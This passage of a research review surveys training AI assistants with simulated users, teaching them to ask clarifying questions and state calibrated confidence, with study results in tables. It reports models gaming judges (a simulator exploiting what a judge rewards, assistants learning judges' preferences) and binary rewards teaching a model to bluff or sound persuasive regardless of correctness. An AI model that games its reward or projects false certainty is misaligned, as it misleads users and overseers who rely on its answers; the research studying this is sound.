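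Simulated users make tasks easier or harder than they are with real users. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with both kinds of user on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82% to 84% of the time when leading commercial models played the user. Two small Qwen models made the tasks harder, lowering the success rate by about 15 points. With models trained to simulate users, the success rate was within about 10 points of the rate with real users.

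Suh and colleagues also found that models prompted to play users almost never end a conversation, even when the prompt tells them how. Their fine-tuned simulated user usually left when the real person had. An assistant trained with a simulated user that never leaves can't learn from it that a tedious reply may make a person leave.

### An experiment that changed only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by training copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulated users. They trained every copy with GRPO, and in the main comparison all the simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two AI judges scored each complete conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. The judges could see the summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant could not.

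They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person talked to two anonymous assistants at once and saw their replies side by side. At every turn the person chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

People preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8). They preferred the assistant trained against a role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (46.5 to 54.9), which is not a detectable preference. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained against the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time.

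The human study used the simplest role-playing user, which made up its own opening message, whereas the fine-tuned user always began with a message a real person had written. The fine-tuned user's advantage could therefore come partly from realistic openings and partly from realistic behaviour later.

WildBench helps to separate the two. It is a benchmark made from real WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues kept out of training. The assistant writes only the last reply of each conversation, and three AI judges that were not used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more of them, and a tie counts as half a win.

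| What the assistant trained against | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing user with real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same, on a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned user (14 billion parameters) | 61.5% | 68.4% |
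| Fine-tuned user (32 billion parameters) | 64.8% | 75.0% |
| Real conversations, one reply at a time | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The gap between the simplest role-playing user and the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned one is 7.9 points. Real first messages account for 3.0 of those points, and varied personas, such as an impatient user or one who types carelessly, account for another 1.1. Fine-tuning still has an advantage beyond these two factors, but the human study probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning alone.

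Enlarging the fine-tuned simulated user clearly helped. The assistant trained against the 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained against the 14-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time. Enlarging the role-playing user had only a small effect. In the cleanest comparison, between two sizes of the same Qwen3 model, the assistant trained against the larger one won 53.3% of the time, give or take 2.7 points, so Suh and colleagues go slightly too far in reporting no significant gain. A more capable model writes more fluently, but that does not make its messages more like those of a person typing in a hurry.

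The last row of the table casts doubt on the whole approach. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant without any simulated user. They gave it real conversations up to some point and rewarded its next reply. On WildBench it beat every assistant trained against a 14-billion-parameter role-playing user and tied with the one trained against the fine-tuned user of that size. WildBench favours this method because it also presents a real conversation and requires one reply. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained against the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained without simulation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on what real users write, with less coming from simulating the rest of the conversation. The human study did not include the assistant trained without simulation, so nobody knows whether people would prefer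 it to the one trained against the fine-tuned user.

### Testing an assistant with users it has not met

An assistant can learn to exploit the quirks of one simulated user. To detect this, Suh and colleagues paired each trained assistant with every simulated user, including one fine-tuned on later conversations with different ChatGPT models. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

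| User in the test | Untrained | Trained against role-playing user | Trained against role-playing user with personas | Trained against fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained against the simplest role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that same user. Earlier projects tested each assistant only with the user it trained against, and by that test alone the simplest user would have seemed excellent for training. When tested with the fine-tuned user, however, the same assistant scored almost 10 points less than the assistant trained against the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned user did best with every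 test user, including role-playing users absent from its training.

The assistant trained against role-play (with real first messages) also fell further behind with each exchange when talking to the fine-tuned user. The gap stayed about the same with a role-playing user, because the later messages were no harder to handle than the early ones.

Suh and colleagues suggest this kind of test as a cheap substitute for a human study. It ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but it exaggerated the gains. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained against simple role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, whereas people could not tell which of the two was better. One likely reason is that the test changed the user but kept the same judges as in training, and the assistant had learned over 100,000 conversations what those judges score highly. On WildBench, with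 different judges, its advantage over the untrained assistant was small. Developers who rely on simulated tests should therefore change the judge as well as the user.

### Why CollabLLM's human study came out better

CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing user, and people preferred the documents they wrote with it. This conflicts less than it seems to with Suh and colleagues' result, because CollabLLM's average gain over the best baseline was only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. The published averages come without a standard deviation, but if we assume it was about one point, CollabLLM would win roughly 53% of head-to-head comparisons with that baseline, which is within Suh and colleagues' interval for their own role-play-trained assistant.

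There are also reasons to expect CollabLLM to do better, the first being its reward. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, using a rubric that covers relevance, usefulness and clarity. Wu and colleagues wrote that rubric only for comparison with CollabLLM's reward, which also counted brevity, engagement and similarity to an article by a human author. CollabLLM's training therefore included real human writing, but in the scoring rather than in the simulated user. The reward can't be the whole explanation, since rewarding only helpfulness did produce a better assistant when the simulated user was more realistic.

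The second reason is that CollabLLM learned partly from a stronger model, while Suh and colleagues' assistant learned only from its own attempts. Before CollabLLM practised on its own replies, Wu and colleagues trained it on conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant. Its interactivity score on the document task rose from 46 to 82 in that earlier stage, then to 92 in the later one. Some of what people liked may therefore be GPT-4o's habits, which the model could have learned even with a mediocre simulated user.

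Wu and colleagues also asked their participants to behave rather like the simulated user, telling them to answer the assistant's questions and to share their notes gradually rather than paste them all in at once. The role-playing prompt similarly called for a vague opening and advised letting details emerge later. People who follow such instructions are an easier test of transfer than people who do as they please.

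A difference in baselines is a less promising explanation. CollabLLM's larger, headline figure for satisfaction probably uses the untrained model as its baseline, but so does Suh and colleagues' 50.6%.

Finally, the two studies measured different things. CollabLLM's participants each rated a single assistant after a whole conversation. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two assistants' replies at every turn, so a question that would help later could be up against a draft that was useful immediately. The assistant that wasn't chosen then had to continue from the other's reply, which made it hard for either to carry out a plan. This method is good at detecting better individual replies but may miss the benefits that conversation-level rewards are meant to produce.

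Neither human study provides much evidence about joint reasoning. Suh and colleagues chose writing because anyone can do it without revealing private information, but it is also where the simulated user seems to matter most. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. In the comments that Suh and colleagues reproduce, people praise headings, length and a natural tone, and nobody mentions a question the assistant asked. People's preference for a reply also doesn't show that it helps them make better decisions. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions made people more satisfied but less careful.

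### Better simulated users

Several groups have since tried to make simulated users more realistic. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that resemblance to real users is an unreliable target on its own. Some measures of resemblance, such as matching the length of real messages or leaving at the right moment, roughly tracked how good the trained assistant was, but others, such as average word length and capitalisation, did not.

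Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulated user for passing as a particular person. They use records of chats with AI assistants and of Reddit discussions. An AI judge sees what the person wrote before, along with the person's real next message and the model's attempt, and scores which one the person wrote. A score *s* of 1 means the judge firmly picks the real message, and 7 means it firmly picks the model's. The reward is

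*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same. Without this cap, the model learned to seem more human to the judge than real people do, by exploiting what the judge looks for.

Wang and colleagues then had 360 people try to pick the real message. A perfect imitation would fool them half the time. On Reddit, they chose the model's message 50% of the time, up from 41% after fine-tuning alone. On chats, they chose it 57% of the time, up from 49%. People therefore found the model's chat messages slightly more convincing than those of real users, which the cap was meant to prevent, and fine-tuning alone had already come close to the ideal 50%. Each choice concerned a single message, so the test can't show whether the simulated user loses patience or changes its mind as a person would. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant against the simulated user.

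Another approach gives the simulated user private reactions. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes what the user thinks of the assistant's reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and then writes the user's next message. This lets it represent people who notice a mistake but simply rephrase their request. But the WildChat conversations don't record what people thought, so the simulator learned from about 229,000 guesses that Gemini 3.1 Pro generated from them.

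Naous and colleagues checked the models' ratings against 909 conversations that people had scored themselves. The 12-billion-parameter model's ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a role-playing model of the same size. For the largest model, the improvement was smaller (0.38 against 0.34) and not statistically significant.

The private rating can also serve as the reward, which removes the need for a separate judge and cuts the computation for training by more than half. Only an AI judge tested the resulting assistants, again on WildBench. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements, and the one trained on private ratings met 41.4%. But assistants trained against a role-playing user with an ordinary judge met 39.8%, and those trained against a plain fine-tuned user met 40.6%. Naous and colleagues describe this as consistent with the findings of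 Suh and colleagues. The order is the same, but the advantage of plain fine-tuning over role-play is less than a point, compared with about 5 points when Suh and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with real first messages. The difference might be because the simulated users were smaller here or because the assistant received a reward for every reply.

MIMESIS, from Meta, combines more kinds of data than the other two. Phan and colleagues first trained it to predict users' messages in 21 million examples. They then used 2,155 conversations in which the users themselves had reported why they wrote each message and how they felt about each reply. From the same conversations, a language model extracted 13 kinds of difficult behaviour. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements after the assistant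 had made progress and refusing to answer a clarifying question.

MIMESIS was trained to produce these behaviours in customer-service scenarios. Its reward there depended mainly on whether the behaviour appeared and came at a sensible moment, and less on whether it sounded natural and fitted the facts. The reward was halved if MIMESIS stated the behaviour ("I am being impatient") instead of acting it out.

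Phan and colleagues then trained one agent against MIMESIS and another against GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine other simulated users. Training against MIMESIS gave better results with all nine, raising the average score from 26.1 to 29.5. An additional step raised it to 31.1. In that step, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thought and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training then reinforced the words in the reply that a copy of the agent found more likely after reading the note. This is the broadest test of its kind among these projects, but all nine test users were language models, and such tests can exaggerate how much difference people would notice.

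All this work makes simulated users more like the people in existing records, who may be the wrong people to imitate for joint reasoning. Gemini labeled 85% of users' reactions in WildChat as neutral, 14% as criticism and about 1% as praise. These users mostly wanted something done, and their assistants rarely offered them a hypothesis to test. A model fine-tuned on these conversations therefore has few examples of how Dr. Di might respond to Lev.

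Suh and colleagues recognise a general form of this problem: as training changes the assistant, it leads conversations into situations the recorded users never faced, where the simulated user may become unrealistic. They propose either starting from real conversations and simulating only a few exchanges, or regularly collecting new conversations with people. They acknowledge that the first option has the drawback of any short look-ahead window.

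The 13 behaviours in MIMESIS also leave out changing one's mind for a good reason, which is the behaviour that matters most in the physics class. In a transcript, a teacher who drops a plan because the evidence has changed can look much like a user who adds requirements late, but only the teacher has responded to a reason. An assistant that trains against MIMESIS gets practice with stubborn and impatient users, but not specifically with users who change their minds when it gives them a good reason to.

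## Training an assistant to ask questions and to state its uncertainty

An assistant can be unsure about what the user wants or about the world. When the tenant asks for a letter about a broken boiler, the assistant may not know whether the tenant wants a repair or a rent reduction, or how long the law gives landlords to fix a boiler. The tenant can say which outcome they want, so the assistant should ask. But the tenant probably doesn't know the law, so the assistant has to give its best answer on that and say how sure it is. Lev's guess about Ty's trouble with words both asks a question and states uncertainty. Researchers have mostly trained these two skills separately, with different rewards.

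### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that assistants rarely ask questions because the raters in preference training can't see how the conversation would continue after one. A complete answer looks better to them, even if it assumes something the user never said. In their example, two leading models of the time answered a question about "football" as though the word had only one meaning.

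In one proposed method, each rater answers the assistant's question and reads the reply that follows before judging whether they got what they wanted. Several raters do this for the same request, since people may mean different things by it. A candidate response's score is the share of raters who end up with the answer they expected.

Suppose three of five raters mean soccer and two mean American football. A direct answer about soccer scores at most 0.6. Asking which sport they mean scores 1.0 if the assistant then answers all five correctly, and 0.8 if it gets one wrong. If all five mean soccer, answering directly and asking can both score 1.0, and the tie goes to the direct answer because it saves a turn.

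Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users. They took real Google queries for which several annotators had recorded the answers they considered right, and had language models play users who each wanted one of those answers. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama 3. F1 rises when a system finds the expected answers and falls when it gives others.

| Training | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
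|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Imitates examples of clarifying questions | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus ordinary one-turn preferences | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| The same, plus judging the answer that follows | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |

The ordinary preferences came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. They added 0.7 and 2.4 points with two other base models but nothing with this one, where judging the answer that follows added 5 points.

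However, asking clarifying questions helped almost as much when the user's question was unambiguous. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help a model find correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, which played the user in the tests, could see the expected answer and hinted at it. The program discarded any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still include hints. A real person who asks a trivia question doesn't know the answer and couldn't give such hints.

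They also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, its choices agreed with human labels of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from choosing at random while asking equally often. So the method was much better at teaching the model what to ask than when to ask.

### SpeakRL and the missing price of a question

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to teach both in *SpeakRL*, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as booking trains and restaurants. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes its private reasoning between one pair of markers and any clarifying question between another. The program hides the reasoning from the user and passes on the question. The markers also let the program score the question separately from the rest of the reply.

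Claude Sonnet 4 created the training data by rewriting dialogues from MultiWOZ, a standard collection of booking conversations, to add ambiguities that only a question could resolve. The resulting dataset has about 25,000 conversations, with labels showing where the assistant should ask a question.

The reward is the sum of two scores. The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the question appear between the right markers in the right order. An AI judge assigns the quality score based on whether the question targets the missing information, is clear and specific, follows from the conversation and moves the task forward. The reward does not depend on whether the booking succeeds.

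| Method | Tasks completed | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Qwen, imitating the conversations | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Qwen, DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen, SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 44.1% | 6.3 |

These results come from simulated users. Task completion rose by 20.5 points and conversations got shorter, presumably because an early question avoids several turns of correction later. But DPO did about as well, and the 0.4-point difference is well within the margins of error. DPO used pairs of conversations with the same goal, one where the assistant asked and succeeded and one where it didn't ask and failed. It seems that this contrast is enough and that the judge's opinion of each question adds little.

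The reward also encourages the model to ask a question in every reply, because a reply without one can get only partial credit for format and none for quality. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not penalise unnecessary questions and that a model could exploit this. The shorter conversations suggest that their model did not. But the test tasks came from the same collection as the training data, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the conversations, played the user and judged the questions.

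*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares ways of training a model to work out what an ambiguous description refers to, using a test that does penalize questions. One trained model asked questions but was right 78.2% of the time, no more often than a model that never asked (79.2%). After the penalty for its questions, it scored 0.486, compared with 0.584 for the model that never asked.

### When a question is worth asking

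Decision theory has a rule for this, and M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, build their training on it. Let *U*(*y*) be the value to the user of an outcome *y*, *h* the conversation so far, *a* a possible question and *o* the user's answer. The *value of information* of the question is

*V*(*a* | *h*) = E*ₒ*[ max*ᵧ* E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*] ] − max*ᵧ* E[*U*(*y*) | *h*]

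The last term is the best result the assistant can expect if it acts now. The term before it is the best result it can expect after hearing the user's answer, averaged over the possible answers. The assistant should ask if the difference is greater than the burden of asking.

M R and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue. The assistant could ask what wood the table is made of or what the family is eating. With invented numbers, a perfect picture might be worth 1. The wrong wood would take off 0.7, since the catalogue sells tables, and the wrong food would take off 0.04. Each question would take off 0.05 for the user's time and patience. If the user answers reliably, the formula reduces to the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess.

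| Question | Chance the best guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Value of asking | Ask, at a cost of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which wood? | 40% | 0.7 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Which food? | 50% | 0.04 | 0.02 | No |
| Which wood, if the user has mentioned an oak range? | 3% | 0.7 | 0.021 | No |

Asking about the food would be a mistake, even though the assistant is less sure about the food than about the wood. Asking the question in the last row would also be a mistake, because the user has practically answered it already.

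The example also shows the weakness of rewarding questions only for the information they yield. The food question yields slightly more information than the first wood question (1 bit against 0.97), but it is worth only a fourteenth as much. Kong and colleagues reward information in this sense. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* does too, rewarding a question by how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. Both projects also score the final result, which should limit this problem.

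The earlier *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to ask questions about moral situations and rewarded questions whose answers could change the verdict. If someone says they offered a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a good question because the verdict is different for a colleague and a toddler, while the answer to "When did you offer it?" changes little. To compute the reward, the program generated one answer that would support the initial verdict and one that would undermine it, then measured how much the resulting verdicts differed. This comes closer to measuring a question's value than counting bits does, but it ignores how likely each answer is, so the question about who received the coffee gets full credit even though few people offer coffee to toddlers.

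### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

An assistant can't calculate the value of a question directly, because it doesn't know how much each detail matters to the user. M R and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding details. They started with long descriptions of photographs, written by people. A language model split each description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?" A program then hid between 1 and 15 of these details, with important ones more likely to be hidden, and another model turned the rest into an ordinary request.

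A simulated user could see the whole description but was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asked as many questions as there were hidden details, then wrote its own description of the picture. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that this description contained.

The training needed only 290 descriptions and used a variant of GRPO with 32 conversations for each request. Details that the assistant could guess from the request tended to appear in all 32 conversations, so guessing them brought little advantage. In effect, the training rewarded questions that revealed details the assistant could not have guessed.

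On 78 new descriptions, again with a simulated user, training raised the share of hidden details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistants had to write the description without asking questions, the untrained one recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

The assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When M R and colleagues let it choose how many to ask, it asked too few, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. This is not surprising, since training had always fixed the number. They also trained a version against simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the ordinary version's 69.1%.

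Training that does include the decision to stop has also had limited success. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model trained with GRPO stopped at the right time and answered correctly in 66% of the cases that needed two questions, but in only 25% of those that needed three. Some of the three-question cases were impossible to resolve within the limit.

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then produced one image. Everyone did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

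| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. The participants wrote their own requests and chose when to stop, and the measure of success did not depend on whether they enjoyed the conversation. The gain in similarity almost doubled, and the difference remained after adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions.

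But the gain in computed similarity is small on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Nobody asked the participants whether they could see the improvement. Their first requests already had a median length of 74 words, which may have left little to add.

The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer. Training limited the number of questions but not their length, which encouraged the assistant to ask for more in each one. People may have stopped sooner because they had said what mattered or because long questions are tiring. The better images support the first explanation, and the shorter rounds suggest that the extra words didn't burden people much.

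The task suits clarifying questions unusually well because the user has a fixed target in view and can check any detail by looking at it. But M R and colleagues point out that people who delegate work often have preferences that are vague or still changing. The reward has the same limit as CollabLLM's, since both need a goal that is fixed in advance.

### What a question tells the user by accident

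Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions made people less careful. Their study included a scenario about buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. In the faulty version, the assistant respected that choice but recommended an arrangement that would take two weeks.

Participants who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52% of its faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. For correct recommendations, the figures were 76% and 61%. Answering questions thus made people more likely to accept both faulty recommendations (by 13 points) and correct ones (by 15 points), but did little to help them tell the two apart. Those who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the error was in a part of the decision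 that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

When the assistant appeared to know what people wanted, they seem to have taken this as evidence that it was right. To correct that impression, the assistant has to say how sure it is of its facts.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches bluffing

Much of the recent training for step-by-step reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As in the City-County Building example, a guess then gets a higher reward on average than a reply without an answer, such as "I don't know". The reward is also the same whether the model states 20% or 90% confidence, so this training doesn't encourage it to say when it is guessing.

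A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading stated probabilities under which honesty gets the best average score. The best-known one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* (between 0 and 1) and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR:

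reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model can't do better than to state *q* = *p*, which removes the last term. What remains, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so honesty about confidence does not cost accuracy. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the averages are:

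| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A guess still receives a reward slightly above zero if the model states its confidence honestly. The penalty therefore lets the model guess but stops it from presenting a guess as knowledge.

Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are suitably bounded. The logarithmic score, another common choice, would not work because its penalty has no upper limit. The honest answer with 20% confidence would score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it, which would score 0.

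They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the two, so a model that is right half the time with a stated confidence of 80% has an error of 0.30. A model could have zero error by always stating its average accuracy, but this wouldn't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be right. The table therefore also gives the *separation*, which is the probability that a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A separation of 0.50 is no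 better than guessing.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Other questions: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
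| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. A second model did nearly as well on the questions it had trained on, but it needed twice the computation and generalized less well to new questions. Even with RLCR, when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher stated confidence about three times in ten.

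An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the improvement may not carry over to every subject. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested the Brier score alone as the reward. This reward cut the calibration error on trivia from 0.42 to 0.16. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, the error stayed at about 0.33, although the separation improved from 0.54 to 0.67. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends Damani and colleagues' approach by also using the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

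All these methods grade the confidence against a known correct answer, but much of what people discuss with an assistant has none. For example, nobody could have graded Lev's guess about Ty at the time. A model may also state a sensible confidence level and then ignore it when choosing what to do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes that calibration research rarely tests for this. An assistant that follows the value-of-information rule must use its confidence, because its decision to ask depends partly on its chance of being wrong.

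### Training on what the listener concludes

A well-calibrated "70%" helps only if the reader takes it as 70%, and most assistants express confidence through words or tone. Two projects from 2024 therefore scored the conclusions a listener drew from the text.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write a paragraph on a topic, which a reader then used to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. A paragraph that leads the reader to give the correct answer 60% gets a reward of log 0.6 = −0.51, while one that confidently misleads the reader into giving it 1% gets −4.6. The logarithm is safe here because there is no separate bonus for one chosen answer, so a deliberately wrong paragraph gains nothing.

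A language model stood in for the reader during training. The trained model, based on Llama 2, wrote sentences such as "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." Band and colleagues then tested it with human readers, who were told to ignore their prior knowledge. The readers' forecasts were at least as accurate as with a version trained only to be factually accurate, and they were much better calibrated.

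*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler decision, in which the listener accepts or rejects an answer. The simulated listener saw each reply with the answer blanked out, so it had to judge by how confident the reply sounded. The best outcomes were accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer was worse, and accepting a wrong one was worst. *LACIE* then used DPO to train the speaker on pairs of replies ranked this way.

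In the human test, people played a trivia game and decided whether to accept answers from a "teammate". Excluding questions they knew the answer to, they accepted 32 wrong answers out of 79 replies from the untrained model and 17 out of 78 from the trained one. They accepted about as many right answers from the untrained model (31) as from the trained one (30). This is a large improvement in people's decisions, but only five people took part, and trivia questions have short answers that are easy to mark.

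The trained model hedged and admitted ignorance more often. It also learned to sound surer when it was right, by adding details and taking an authoritative tone. In one reply it gave December as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, stated 100% confidence and added "Duh." If the labels for correct answers were unreliable, the same training would presumably teach a model to be persuasive whether or not it was right. *ConfTuner* (2025) criticises the method for relying on a language model to judge which replies sound confident.

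### Whether people use stated confidence well

Ordinary preference training discourages assistants from asking questions and stating uncertainty, because raters tend to prefer replies that sound certain, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. Even when an assistant shows its uncertainty, people may not use that information as intended.

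*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared three ways of displaying uncertainty. Marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking it for each stated relation did not make people agree with the AI more often, but they clicked fewer links and searched the web less, seemingly because they relied on the display instead of checking for themselves. Giving one level of uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final decisions, as did marking each relation.

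People can learn to interpret a source that misstates its confidence, if they find out each time whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual puzzle along with its stated confidence. The puzzle was impossible to judge by eye, so participants had only the confidence to help them decide whether the AI was right. They learned the truth after each of the 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

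| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (surer when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with an overconfident AI as with an ordinary one, because they had learned to discount what it said. The reversed signal was the only one that many people failed to learn to use, and 44% of that group never did.

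This suggests that separation matters more than calibration for someone who uses the same assistant often and sees the results. But the confidence in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have reached 97%. The confidence of Damani and colleagues' model is a much weaker signal, and people might take far longer to learn to read it.

Users also seldom learn immediately whether an assistant was right, so the first ten trials are probably a better guide to everyday use than the last ten. In the first ten, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers, while people with the ordinary AI accepted 48%.

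## Building a causal explanation together

Stated confidence is of limited use when neither party knows why something keeps going wrong. They then need an account of the causes that both can inspect and correct. Jain and a co-author, Mudita Khurana, propose training assistants to build such accounts with people, and they sketch the quantity that the training would maximise:

*J* = E[ Σₜ γᵗ*r*ₜ ] − λ₁ E[ *d*₁(*W*ᴬ, *W*ᴴ) ] − λ₂ E[ *d*₂(*G*ᴬ, *G*ᴴ) ]

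The first term is the ordinary task reward. *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *W*ᴬ stands for the assistant's beliefs about what causes what, *W*ᴴ for the human's, and *d*₁ for the distance between them. *G*ᴬ and *G*ᴴ stand for the assistant's and the human's goals, and *d*₂ for the distance between those. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalty for each distance, and E is the average over the ways events might unfold.

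Jain and Khurana offer the formula for an ideal case in which a program could observe both sets of beliefs. In practice, the program would have to compare what the two parties say, do or write down, such as their *causal maps* (diagrams of what each thinks causes what). Jain and Khurana would also limit the comparison to the causes and goals that matter to the current task, since nobody could write down everything an expert believes.

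### Counting the differences between two maps

One measure they suggest is the *structural Hamming distance*. *CauTion* (2026) uses it to grade causal maps produced by software, and defines it as the smallest number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn one map into the other.

In an invented example, a bakery's loaves have come out flat on several mornings. The baker blames a new flour. The assistant has the kitchen's temperature readings and suspects the cold.

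- Baker's map: new flour → weak rise → flat loaves
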